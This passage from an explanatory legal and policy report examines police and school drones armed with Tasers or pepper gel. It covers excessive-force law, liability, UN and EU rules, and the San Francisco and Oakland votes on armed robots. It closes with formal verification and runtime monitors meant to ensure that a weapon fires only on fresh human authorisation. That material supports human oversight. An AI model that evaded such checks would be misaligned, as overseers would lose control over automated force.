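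The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, the Carolinas and the Virginias, went further in 2016. Ronald Armstrong, who was mentally ill, had fled a North Carolina hospital. According to Welty's *Fourth Circuit Issues a Major Opinion on the Use of Tasers*, a doctor had found him a danger to himself but had not found him a danger to others. Armstrong wrapped himself around a signpost, and an officer shocked him five times in about two minutes. Armstrong died soon afterwards.

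In *Estate of Armstrong Ex Rel. Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst*, Judge Thacker (2016) wrote that police may use a Taser only in an emergency that creates an immediate safety risk, and only if the Taser is reasonably likely to remove that risk. The second condition could rule out some drone shots even in an emergency, for example against an attacker in body armour. Sgarlat notes in *Fourth Circuit Finds Repeated Tasering of Mentally Ill Man Excessive Force* that the court had already found pepper spray excessive against minimal, non-violent resistance. The same limits would therefore probably apply to pepper gel.

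Neither ruling binds the courts in Florida, Georgia or Colorado, where schools are installing Mithril's drones. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and Georgia, has been more permissive. In Draper v. Reynolds (2004) it accepted a single Taser shock to a truck driver who had shouted at an officer and ignored repeated orders to fetch his papers. A drone operator could therefore break the law in North Carolina with a shock that a court in Georgia would allow.

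### A knife in an empty corridor

Suppose a man with a kitchen knife stands alone in a school corridor. He has not attacked anyone. The classroom doors are locked, officers are five minutes away, and a drone with a Taser hovers a few metres in front of him. The pilot orders him to drop the knife, but he doesn't respond.

An officer standing in the drone's place could probably use a Taser lawfully, because the man could reach the officer in about a second. The pilot can't claim that danger, because if the man swings at the drone, he threatens only property. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari point out in *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) that even shooting at a police robot hardly justifies using force on the shooter.

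Isaacs and his two co-authors, who all helped write the report on Project ION, distinguish rules that limit police power from rules that extend it. The limits should generally apply to robots too, because an unjustified shock hurts just as much when a robot delivers it. Many of the extra powers exist because officers put themselves in danger, so there is much less reason to give them to someone operating a robot remotely.

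The other Graham factors do little to justify force. As far as the pilot knows, the man's only crime is bringing a knife into a school, and he is neither fleeing nor fighting. Any justification therefore depends mainly on the danger to the people behind the doors.

Wanebo would have courts distinguish between a person who poses an imminent threat and one who is merely in a position to pose one. The difference may depend on a few metres. If the man can run at five metres per second, he would need four seconds to reach an open door 20 metres away. A pilot who takes nearly three seconds to notice, aim and fire could wait until the man starts running. If the door were ten metres away, the man would reach it in two seconds, before the pilot could fire, so the pilot would have a better case for firing before he runs.

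The drone therefore raises the legal standard for force in this case. This may seem perverse, because somebody eventually has to take the knife from the man, and officers who go in without using the drone may end up shooting him. That risk is a good argument for a shock once talking has failed and officers are ready to handcuff him, but it doesn't justify one five minutes before they arrive.

Courts give officers leeway because they may be in danger and because they may have little time. A remote weapon undermines the first reason, as several writers have noticed. Police Chief Magazine's *Considering the Remote Use of Force via Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* observes that police guidelines and court rulings assume an officer at the scene. Law professor Elizabeth Joh, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, said the rules assume "human decision-making about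 immediate human threats".

Wanebo also thinks that an officer using a remote-controlled vehicle "undoubtedly" has time to consider the options. That was true in Dallas in 2016, where police negotiated for hours before they sent in the robot with the bomb, but not of a pilot who has three seconds to stop a school shooting. That pilot should get the usual allowance for a rushed decision, but not for fear.

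Wanebo proposes adding four considerations to Graham for deadly force: how much time the officer had, whether less deadly options were available and considered, whether the situation was changing, and whether the threat was actual or only potential. He found the Dallas killing reckless but constitutional even under this stricter test. Model jury instructions in the western states already include part of his proposal. The Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights Fourth Amendment Unreasonable Seizure of Person Excessive Force* lists the time an officer had, the alternative methods available and the number of lives at risk.

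None of these rules would prevent a drone pilot from stopping someone who is shooting students, because the threat to others would justify even deadly force.

### What the operator knows

Courts judge force by the facts the officer knew at the time. For a remote operator, these include what the video shows and what teachers or other officers have reported. A court would probably compare the operator with a reasonable operator watching the same screen, since a pilot in Austin can't see behind the camera. But this could reward bad equipment, because a blurrier picture makes it more reasonable to mistake a phone for a knife. Barnes offers a partial remedy, because a court could also consider the earlier decision to rely on such a poor view.

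Software output can be one of the facts, but it shouldn't be given more weight than its reliability supports. The Supreme Court has ruled on two similar kinds of information. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), police searched a teenager at a bus stop after an anonymous caller said he was carrying a gun. He was, but the justices held unanimously that the tip alone could not justify even a frisk. In Florida v. Harris (2013), they upheld a vehicle search after a trained dog signalled drugs, and gave more weight to the dog's results in controlled tests than to its record in the field.

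A gun detector could be closer to either case, depending on its results in independent tests. But those cases concerned searches, and an electric shock should require much more justification. A gun alert also leaves out most of what Graham requires, such as whether the person is threatening anyone. The operator has to get that from the video or from people at the scene.

Judges defer to police partly because they credit officers with special skill. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* argues that automation would undermine that belief. If the software picks the suspect and the operator only approves the choice, a court has little reason to defer to the operator's experience and would need to know how often the software is wrong.

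With autonomous force, there might be no operator whose knowledge a court could examine. The software may have processed a great deal of information that no officer knew. A court would have to look at what officials knew when they switched the machine on, and they could not have known who would be present when it used force.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Qualified immunity can prevent even a person who proves that police used excessive force from receiving damages. It protects officers unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which in practice often means that an earlier court has condemned nearly the same conduct. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who surrendered by sitting with his arms raised before police released a dog on him. An earlier ruling had forbidden releasing a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the judges considered that case too different and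 dismissed his claim.

The courts found the Taser use excessive in both Bryan's case and Armstrong's, but granted the officers immunity because the law had not been clear enough. As Isaacs and colleagues warn, the first people wrongly shocked by a drone could face the same problem, since every new feature gives the police another way to argue that the facts are unprecedented.

Victims can reasonably reply that the same rules apply to drones. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, wrote after the Dallas killing that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer uses lethal force with a robot or a gun. If that is right, the existing Taser rulings also cover drones, and using one to shock a handcuffed person is as clearly unlawful as doing so with a handheld Taser.

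If targeting software swings the aim off the attacker and the probes hit a student behind them, many courts would say that the pilot did not seize the student, because the pilot never meant to stop the student. The student could then win a constitutional claim only by showing that the pilot's conduct "shocks the conscience", which is very hard, and would otherwise have to rely on state injury law. But if the software marks the wrong person and the pilot shocks that person on purpose, the shock is still a seizure, and the court would decide whether the mistake was reasonable.

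Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by what went wrong:

- If police misuse a robot that works as designed, they should pay. The maker might also be liable if it could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it, for instance with a firing lock-out.
- If the robot malfunctions during a proper task, courts could presume that the maker is at fault. Police might still be liable for using it somewhere a malfunction was especially dangerous.
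- If the robot completes a proper task in an unexpected and harmful way, both could be liable.

They also suggest that the operator's liability should increase with the degree of automation, to discourage police from leaving difficult judgments to a machine. This makes sense for the department that chooses the machine, but it is less fair to a pilot who has two seconds to notice that the software is aiming at the wrong spot.

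Suing the city may work better. Cities have no qualified immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation, and one officer's bad decision usually isn't a policy. A standing instruction to shock everyone with a knife would be a policy, so automating the decision could make a city easier to sue.

Isaacs and colleagues would add a compensation fund, modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines. Makers and buyers of police robots would pay into it at rates that depend on each product's safeguards and past claims. Victims would claim against the fund, so qualified immunity would not apply. The fund seems worthwhile because it would pay people whom the courts now turn away and would make unsafe drones more expensive.

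### Whether private pilots must follow the same rules

The Constitution limits governments, but people can also sue private contractors for constitutional violations if the contractors act on the state's behalf. In West v. Atkins (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract acted on the state's behalf. A pilot employed by Mithril, a private company, probably does too when firing in a public school with a sworn officer's permission.

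Such a pilot might have less protection than the officer. The Supreme Court denied qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison in Richardson v. McKnight (1997), partly because competition and insurance already affect how a company behaves. In Filarsky v. Delia (2012), it granted immunity to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. Mithril looks more like the prison company, since it provides a continuing service with its own staff. Its case for immunity would be stronger if a public officer closely supervised each use of force.

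It is less clear whether the Constitution applies at John Adams Academy, the Colorado charter school, because appeals courts have disagreed about when charter schools act for the state. At a fully private school, it would probably not apply unless police took part. A victim could sue for battery, and the pilot would have to show that the force was a reasonable way to protect someone from imminent attack. In the case of the man in the corridor, this test could be stricter than the constitutional one, because private citizens usually may not shock someone merely for ignoring an order. In Florida, however, people who justifiably use force to defend others are immune from civil suits.

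So the same pilot could face different rules in two schools on the same day. A contract could avoid this by requiring Mithril to follow the constitutional limits everywhere and letting anyone injured enforce that promise.

### What international standards add

Under the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN congress adopted in 1990, police must try non-violent means first. If force is unavoidable, they must use it with restraint and in proportion to the offence and the legitimate aim, and they must minimise injury. The principles also call for careful evaluation of "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to reduce the danger to bystanders.

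UN Human Rights built on these in its guidance on less-lethal weapons, published in final form in 2020. Three principles in the guidance apply directly to the corridor. Necessity means that police may use force only when they have no reasonable alternative at that moment, and then only the minimum needed. Proportionality means that the expected harm must fit the threat, so police may not risk moderate or severe injury just to make a passive person obey. Precaution covers planning. Officers should delay contact if this makes violence less likely and puts nobody in danger.

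A drone often makes such a delay possible, because it can watch the man while everyone stays behind a locked door. American law doesn't generally require police to choose the least harmful option, so the two sets of rules sometimes give different answers:

| What the man with the knife does | American case law | UN standards |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still and ignores orders | Probably unlawful under Bryan and Armstrong; uncertain in Florida and Georgia | Unlawful while waiting is safe |
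| Holds the knife to his own throat | Uncertain; depends partly on whether a shock would help | Lawful only if nothing milder would protect him |
| Runs towards an open classroom | Probably lawful | Lawful if nothing milder would stop him in time |
| Drops the knife and raises his hands | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The guidance allows police to adopt weapons that deliver force "through remote control, automatically, or autonomously" only if the state can ensure that their normal use would comply with national and international law. This puts the burden of proof on the police but does not ban such weapons. A government that trusted its software could argue that an autonomous Taser met the condition, although the guidance's separate call for "an appropriate measure of human control" would weaken that argument.

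The guidance also requires governments to ensure that nobody punishes an official for refusing an illegal order to use a less-lethal weapon. States must regulate private security companies, and a company doing law enforcement must promptly report any death or injury its weapons cause.

Christof Heyns urged countries to bring their laws on police force into line with international standards in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). American courts don't enforce the UN principles or the guidance. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is the treaty behind many of them, but declared that the treaty's main articles do not by themselves give people rights they can enforce in American courts.

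European judges can enforce a similar duty of precaution. In McCann v. United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar. Soldiers shot them because their superiors had wrongly told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but by ten votes to nine it held the United Kingdom responsible for how it had planned and controlled the operation. A drone pilot who relies on a false gun alert would be in much the same position as those soldiers, and in Europe the victim could challenge the decision to give the pilot an unreliable alert.

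### Whether the EU AI Act would require a human decision

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it. This would help a drone operator only if the Act classes the drone's software as high-risk.

The EU AI Act might not classify autonomous non-lethal force systems as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in policing includes assessing the reliability of evidence and the risk that someone will offend, but it does not mention using force or aiming a weapon. The list covers software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, but does not clearly cover software that only looks for guns. The other route to high-risk status is through EU product-safety law, but the EU's machinery rules have traditionally excluded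 weapons. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but this exemption does not cover ordinary policing.

An armed drone with face recognition would probably need human oversight, but one that targeted anyone holding a gun might not. This is strange, because the second drone could be more dangerous to bystanders and plain-clothes officers.

Even where Article 14 applies, it does not require a person to decide on each shot. A drone that fires unless somebody presses stop might comply if the overseer had a realistic chance to intervene. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

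An older EU law, the 2016 directive on police data, may apply more directly to autonomous force. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. A drone that used video of someone to select and shock them would seem to make such a decision. But national law can authorise exceptions if it gives the person a right to human intervention, which is of little use after the shock.

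### Does existing law already forbid autonomous force?

Use-of-force law can be read to require a human to decide each use of force. Reasonableness depends on the facts of each encounter as an officer knew them, and when a machine acts alone, no officer has weighed those facts. Courts have also refused to let people use a device to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. In Katko v. Briney (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a trespasser in the leg. The state supreme court held the couple liable because they could not lawfully have shot him for trespassing if they had been there.

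This reasoning works well against a crude standing instruction, such as an order to shock everyone holding a gun. Many Americans may lawfully carry guns, so that order would plainly produce illegal force.

This argument is weaker against software that fires only during an actual attack. The Graham test is objective, so motives don't matter. If a machine shocks a man as he raises a knife over a student, a judge could find that the facts justified the force even though nobody chose to use it. Katko doesn't rule this out, since a person who was present could have defended the student. A court could treat the lack of a human decision as one circumstance that makes force less reasonable, but the Supreme Court has never said that it must.

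On the better reading, then, many uses of autonomous force would violate existing American law, but the law does not ban the practice. It is also poor at preventing harm. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop asked for a court order against such chokeholds. The Supreme Court refused because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again. Someone who fears an armed drone that has never been used on them would have similar trouble getting a court order against it.

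A new rule could require a person to decide on each use of force, and allow force only to protect people, not to protect the drone or to make someone obey. It would apply equally to police and private operators. Isaacs and colleagues call autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter" and see a strong case for never arming police robots. They suggest that if lawmakers do allow armed robots, their use of force should be limited to situations where police would otherwise use lethal force, with a supervisor's approval beforehand and an independent public review afterwards.

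Courts could develop some of these limits, but only after people have been hurt. Even then, qualified immunity lets judges dismiss a case without deciding whether the force was lawful, so the next operator may still not know what the law allows.

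## Votes and statutes on arming police robots

A city council or state legislature can decide, before anyone is hurt, whether police may arm a robot. No elected body had done so in Dallas when police there used a robot to kill a man.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, Chief David Brown asked for a plan that would keep his officers out of Johnson's line of fire. Police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to Johnson and detonated the explosive. *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) describes this as the first reported time American police used a robot for deadly force.

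Officers operated the robot remotely, steering it and triggering the explosive themselves. The department's general rules on deadly force applied, but no public rule covered killing by robot. Brown said afterwards that he would do it again, and a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Even if his decision was right, Dallas residents learned only from the news that their police could kill this way.

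### How California's AB 481 works

AB 481, a California law signed in September 2021, requires police to seek prior approval for a long list of "military equipment", wherever they bought it. The list, reproduced in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), includes remotely piloted drones and ground robots, armoured vehicles, tear gas and pepper balls, but not officers' handheld pepper spray.

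A separate entry covers "weaponized aircraft, vessels, or vehicles of any kind". That entry matters for autonomous force because a machine that steers itself might not count as "remotely piloted".

Police must first publish a draft policy that describes each type of equipment, its cost, its permitted uses, the training officers need, who checks that they follow the rules, and how residents can complain. The governing body, usually a city council or county board, then votes on the policy in public. Where no elected body directly oversees a police force, an appointed one decides, as the University of California Regents explain in their paper on the law.

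The governing body may approve the equipment only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect civil liberties. Police then report every year on how they used the equipment, what complaints they received and whether anyone broke the policy. They hold a public meeting on the report, and the governing body decides whether to renew its approval.

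California police also need a new vote before they use equipment they already have for a new purpose, so a department there could not lawfully do what Dallas police did unless its policy already allowed it.

### San Francisco allows deadly robots, then bans them

San Francisco's police acquired ground robots between 2010 and 2017, mostly to deal with bombs, but had no written policy on using them for force until AB 481 required one. While the policy was in committee, Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed a sentence barring the use of robots for force against any person. The police struck it out and proposed that robots could kill when lives were at imminent risk and that risk "outweighs any other force option".

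San Francisco's elected council, the Board of Supervisors, tightened the city's policy on police use of robots to kill on 29 November 2022. Before using a robot this way, officers would have to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise it. The amended policy passed by 8 votes to 3, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2022).

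These conditions were looser than they sound, since officers could skip every alternative if they judged that none would work. But the policy named the people who would answer for the decision, which nobody had done in Dallas.

Chief William Scott called deadly robots a last resort for a time when mass violence was becoming more common. "We need the option to be able to save lives," he said. In its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. It wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge to break into a building or to incapacitate or disorient someone dangerous. Some supporters also argued that officers who were out of danger would kill less often.

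More than 100 people, including the three supervisors who had voted no, protested outside City Hall on 5 December. One of them, Hillary Ronen, complained that police had not given the public 30 days' notice of the policy. Gordon Mar, who had voted yes, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

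The next day the board reversed itself. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 6 December, the supervisors voted 8 to 3 to add a ban on robots "as a deadly force option", then 11 to 0 for the whole ordinance, which police needed to keep using their other equipment. News reports give different counts because the board voted more than once. Wynkoop's *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All* gives the vote as 8 to 3, while the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) calls it unanimous.

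Five of the eight supervisors who had approved deadly robots a week earlier voted to ban them. Peskin's first motion that afternoon, which passed 6 to 5, would only have deleted the conditions the board had added in November. Read literally, it would have restored the police department's looser wording by mistake, and the board rescinded the motion before adding the ban.

The board also sent a copy of the robot policy back to its Rules Committee so that it could later consider allowing deadly force in limited cases. It gave the ordinance final approval by 10 votes to 1 on 13 December, and the ban took effect in January 2023.

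### San Francisco's rules today

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contains the ban, so the referral to committee has not changed the rule. The policy lists 17 ground robots, five of them broken, and allows officers to use robots in arrests, emergencies and searches with a warrant, among other situations.

In March 2024, 54% of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, a ballot measure that Mayor London Breed had promoted. It authorised police to use drones in vehicle pursuits and criminal investigations, and required the department to use technology "to the maximum extent possible", subject to the city's protections for privacy and civil liberties.

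Proposition E also made police technology harder to restrict. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Implementation of Proposition E* (2024) explains that police may use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before the board can disapprove it. The Police Commission, the civilian body that sets department policy, can no longer impose new limits on police technology without the board's approval. According to the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), the board needs eight of its eleven votes to amend the measure until 1 January 2027, when a simple majority will be enough.

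None of this appears to lift the ban on deadly robots. Proposition E overrides conflicting city ordinances, but the ban is easy to read as one of the civil liberties protections it leaves in place. A city ballot measure also cannot override AB 481, a state law. The measure has a larger effect on future rules. If the Police Commission wanted to forbid robots with pepper weapons, it would now have to persuade the board first.

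San Francisco's drone rules are stricter than its robot rules. The San Francisco Police Department's *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Technical Services Unit (TSU) (24-01)* (2024) forbids officers to use drones for force or fit them with "weapons of any kind." A June draft order from the department, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), keeps the ban on force but drops the separate sentence about weapons. This change would preserve the more important ban but remove the one that is easier to enforce.

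### Oakland swaps a shotgun for pepper spray

Oakland's debate began with the disruptor, a bomb-disposal tool that police can mount on a robot. It fires a blank shotgun shell to break up a suspicious device. *Calif. PD Looks at Using Robots Armed with Shotgun Rounds* reports that Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz told a police oversight subcommittee meeting in September 2022 that "a live round can go in". He imagined a case in which officers could not reach an active shooter fortified inside a house. Jennifer Tu, a subcommittee member, asked for a rule against live ammunition.

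Government Technology reported in October that the department still wanted the option despite the objections. The department then backed down under public pressure and chose pepper spray for the robots instead, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022).

Oakland's opponents therefore stopped a robot with a shotgun but got one with pepper spray, which is less lethal. That is an improvement for anyone the robot might otherwise have shot. But police would probably use pepper spray far more often than a shotgun, as they did with Tasers in Chicago, and the objection to live rounds gave nobody a reason to discuss how often police would use the spray.

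### What the votes left open

San Francisco and Oakland both debated the use of lethal force by remotely operated police robots. Neither city's vote covered Taser drones or machines that select their own targets.

San Francisco's policy on ground robots does not mention less-lethal force, so it neither allows nor forbids mounting one of the police department's pepper-ball launchers on a robot. Under AB 481, police need approval to use equipment in a new way, so mounting one should require approval first. But the policy allows robots in "criminal apprehensions", and the department could argue that this already covers a robot that sprays a suspect.

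A ban on deadly force by robots is hard to apply to an explosive before it goes off, because the ban can depend on how badly someone gets hurt. The department classes the charge it wanted to put on a robot as intermediate force, and as deadly force only if it kills or seriously injures someone. If officers sent a robot with a charge meant only to disorient a gunman, they could claim in advance that it was not a "deadly force option".

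Neither city has a clear rule on autonomous force by ground robots. San Francisco's policy describes its robots as remotely controlled but sets no rule on autonomy. A footnote in the Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26* excludes "autonomous or partially autonomous robots", so the policy covers only machines that people control directly. The exclusion could mean that Oakland police are barred from using autonomous robots, because none have been approved, or that they can use them without following the policy's safeguards. AB 481 supports the first reading if the robot is armed. Partly autonomous robots are more likely to cause a problem, because ordinary robots increasingly steer themselves around obstacles, and it is unclear how much self-steering would put a robot outside the policy.

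### State laws on armed drones

North Dakota passed the first American law on arming police drones in 2015. Rick Becker, the state representative who introduced the bill, wanted to ban all weapons on them. After police lobbying, legislators narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, which left Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets legal. No North Dakota department appears to have used a drone armed this way since, so the exemption has had less effect than critics feared, but state law still allows such drones.

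Other states drew the line elsewhere:

| State | Who must comply | What the law forbids on drones | Could police fit pepper gel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Police | Lethal weapons | Yes |
| Virginia | State and local agencies | "Weaponized" drones | Probably not |
| Vermont | Everyone | Dangerous or deadly weapons, and firing any projectile | Unclear |
| Illinois | Police | Any weapon, lethal or not | No |
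| Florida | Any "person" | Attached weapons, as state law defines them | Apparently not |

Illinois has the clearest rule because nobody has to decide whether a weapon is lethal. Vermont's ban on projectiles would cover a Taser's probes, but a jet of gel is harder to classify.

These five laws cover only aircraft, so a ground robot with a Taser would fall outside them. The robots in Dallas, San Francisco and Oakland were all ground robots. Federal law is also limited to aircraft. Since 2018 Congress has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it, but the agency does not regulate indoor spaces such as school corridors.

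### Florida's ban and its school drones

Florida's law is the most important of these for now, because the state is paying for Mithril's drones in three schools. Section 330.411, *Prohibited possession, alteration, or operation of unmanned aircraft or unmanned aircraft system* (Florida Senate, 2025), forbids anyone from knowingly possessing or operating a drone with an attached weapon. A violation is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. The section makes no exception for police or schools.

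Whether the statute covers the school drones depends on the word "weapon", which it defines by reference to Florida's gun laws. That definition includes a "chemical weapon or device" but excludes self-defence sprays that people carry on their person and that hold no more than two ounces. A launcher bolted to a drone does not fit this exception well, even if it holds very little gel. On a plain reading, Florida therefore seems to forbid the school drones it is funding.

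The state could answer that a general criminal law does not bind the government unless the legislature says so. That argument might protect a sheriff's office, but it is less convincing for a private company such as Mithril. The state also cannot rely on the budget, because Florida's constitution does not let legislators use a spending bill to change other laws. No court ruling or official opinion appears to have settled the question.

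Prosecutors are unlikely to charge anyone over a programme the governor approved. The legal uncertainty matters more if a drone injures a student. The student's lawyers could argue that the company was committing a crime by flying it. Legislators could remove the uncertainty by writing an explicit exception, and to write it they would also have to decide which weapons a school drone may carry and who may fire them.

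Section 330.411 might treat other drones more leniently. It does not list electric weapons, which Florida defines separately, so the legal argument for owning a Taser drone could be stronger than the one for a pepper drone. A drone with no attached weapon would probably be legal to own, although ramming someone with it could do more harm than the gel.

### A public vote or a line in the budget

Florida's elected legislators voted on the school drones only as one small item in the state budget. That vote set how much to spend, but it did not require a published policy on when a pilot may fire, a finding that no safer alternative exists, or a yearly report on what the pilots did. Axon's ethics board had wanted lawmakers to authorise the drones themselves, which a budget line does only in the loosest sense.

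The San Francisco supervisors considered written text specifying when a robot could kill, so residents could object to particular words and supervisors could amend them. Opponents of a budget line can only ask legislators to remove the funding. In Colorado, where a charter school is paying with private donations, there was no public money to vote on.

AB 481 might not have closed this gap. It applies to police agencies, including school district police, but a California school without its own police force could presumably hire a private company to fly the drones. A legislature that wants a public vote on armed drones in schools would have to require it no matter who operates the drones.

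### How well local votes restrain police

The best evidence for local votes is that San Francisco's board reversed its decision within a week, before any robot had hurt anyone. AB 481 had made police write down a power they might otherwise have improvised, so residents could read it and object. The resulting ban has lasted more than three years. Oakland's police gave up live rounds for their robots after a similar public argument.

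Opponents had unusual advantages in both cases. Reporters around the world covered San Francisco's "killer robots", but a proposal for pepper gel would probably have attracted much less attention. The American Friends Service Committee (2025), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against police militarisation, found that some governing bodies take AB 481 seriously while others approve police policies and reports without comment.

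San Francisco police bought six drones in May 2024 and used them over the summer to watch fireworks and follow suspected car thieves, according to Mission Local's *Police drones are being deployed in San Francisco, SFPD announces* (2024). The San Francisco Board of Supervisors did not approve the drones until September, when it passed *Ordinance No. 233-24* (2024) by 9 to 2.

Scott insisted that the department had complied with state law and pointed to the ordinance then pending. That defence is weak because AB 481 requires approval before police acquire the equipment. The Washington Examiner's *SFPD in trouble over buying and using drones illegally* reported that the department's policy manager had warned colleagues that "Prop. E does not supersede state law".

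A better argument for the drones is that 54% of voters had just asked for them. *Drones in SF, 1 Year Later* (Woods, 2025) also quotes Brian Hofer, who runs a privacy group and thinks the purchase was illegal, as calling drones "the best de-escalation tool I've ever seen". He meant unarmed drones that show officers what they are walking into, so his praise does not extend to a drone with a Taser, but it does suggest that a slow approval process can delay useful equipment.

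The department faced few consequences for buying the drones early. Saira Hussain, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Woods that AB 481 "doesn't have an enforcement action". A governing body can refuse to renew its approval, but the San Francisco board approved the drones.

The yearly reviews are uneven too. The American Friends Service Committee's *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* reports that San Francisco police posted their first annual equipment report in June 2024, about half a year late. A month earlier, Supervisor Dean Preston had written to Scott to ask where it was, and his questions also brought the drone purchase to light. In Oakland, the 2024 report was not complete until August 2025, according to a November paper by the City of Oakland (2025). The report had at first failed to link the department's robots to the policy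 that governs them. Somebody noticed both problems, which would not have happened without the law, but only after months in which the public could not properly check what police had done.

Elected bodies can also loosen their own restrictions, so opponents of armed robots cannot treat one successful vote as permanent. In July 2026, *Resolution Reinstating the Berkeley Police Department's Ability to Use Tear Gas* (Kesarwani, 2026) asked the Berkeley council to allow tear gas again in life-threatening incidents and to lift a moratorium on pepper spray that dated from the COVID-19 pandemic. This is how the process should work, since a named councillor proposed specific limits in public.

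Scott's argument for keeping a deadly option deserves some weight. If a gunman barricaded himself in San Francisco as Johnson did in Dallas, the ban might force officers to wait or risk their lives. But such cases are very rare, and police can usually contain the person and keep negotiating. Supervisors could reasonably accept that risk to avoid the wider use of armed robots, and they are better placed than a police chief to make that decision for the city.

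Local votes would restrain police more if breaking AB 481 had consequences. California could bar departments from spending money on unapproved equipment, or let residents ask a court to stop its use. Cities could also write broader rules, like the sentence San Francisco's police struck from the draft in 2022, which would have covered pepper gel, Tasers and autonomous force as well as explosives.

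## What it would take to verify such a system

If a legislature requires a person to decide on every shot, somebody has to check that the drones comply. Residents can't tell from a published policy whether the software waits for the operator.

The method of verification depends on the claim. Engineers can prove some claims about software, such as the claim that the weapon never fires without authorisation, but they can only test others by measurement, such as a claim about how often the drone hits the right person. Claims about people and institutions, such as the claim that nobody can alter the records, need repeated inspection by outsiders.

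### Rules that engineers can prove

Four rules for a drone's weapon are simple enough to prove:

- It never fires without a fresh authorisation for this particular use.
- It always stops when the operator tells it to.
- It locks itself if the link to the operator drops.
- It never delivers more than a set dose.

Engineers must first define the terms. Suppose an authorisation counts as fresh if the operator gave it within the last two seconds for the suspect now marked on the screen, no shot has used it yet, and nobody has pressed stop since. In plain words, the first rule is then "whenever the weapon fires, there is a fresh authorisation". Engineers can write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

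G (fire → fresh)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The rule about the link also needs a deadline:

G (link down → F≤0.5 locked)

Here F≤0.5 means "at some point within the next half second".

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of the controller can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. For a badly designed controller, it might find this sequence:

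1. The pilot authorises a shot, but a congested link delays the message.
2. The suspect drops the gun, and the pilot presses stop.
3. The stop command arrives first, and the drone obeys it.
4. The delayed authorisation arrives. The drone treats it as new and fires.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault because it depends on unusual timing. The engineers could fix it by recording when the pilot presses the button instead of when the message arrives, and making each stop command cancel all earlier authorisations. They would then run the checker again.

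The main limit on verification is the system's size. A controller with 20 on-off settings has about a million possible combinations, which a computer can search quickly. With 300 settings, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid checking every combination, but *Computing on the Fly* (2026) notes that formal proof still scales poorly to AI models with millions of parameters. The part that controls the trigger should therefore be small and separate from the software that recognises people.

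Physics limits these guarantees too. Software can cut a Taser's current and time how long it runs, but it can't predict how a particular person's heart will respond or recall gel that is already in the air. Ramming is the hardest case because a drone flying at 60 miles per hour needs about 18 metres to stop, even if it brakes at twice the acceleration of gravity. If the suspect is five metres away, a command to stop comes too late, however thoroughly the software has been verified.

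### Monitors that can block the rest of the software

Most of a drone's software is too large to prove correct, but engineers can add a runtime monitor. This is a small program that checks a running system against a formal specification, as *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) explains.

Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, worked with researchers on monitors for its VoloDrone, which can carry 200 kilograms of cargo. In a simple example from *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024), the monitor calculates the aircraft's average altitude over the last minute, updates it every second, and warns the operator if it is above a limit. The team tested its monitors on recorded flight data, then in simulation, then on the aircraft's hardware, and finally in flight, although not all of them reached test flights. These monitors informed the pilot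 but did not intervene.

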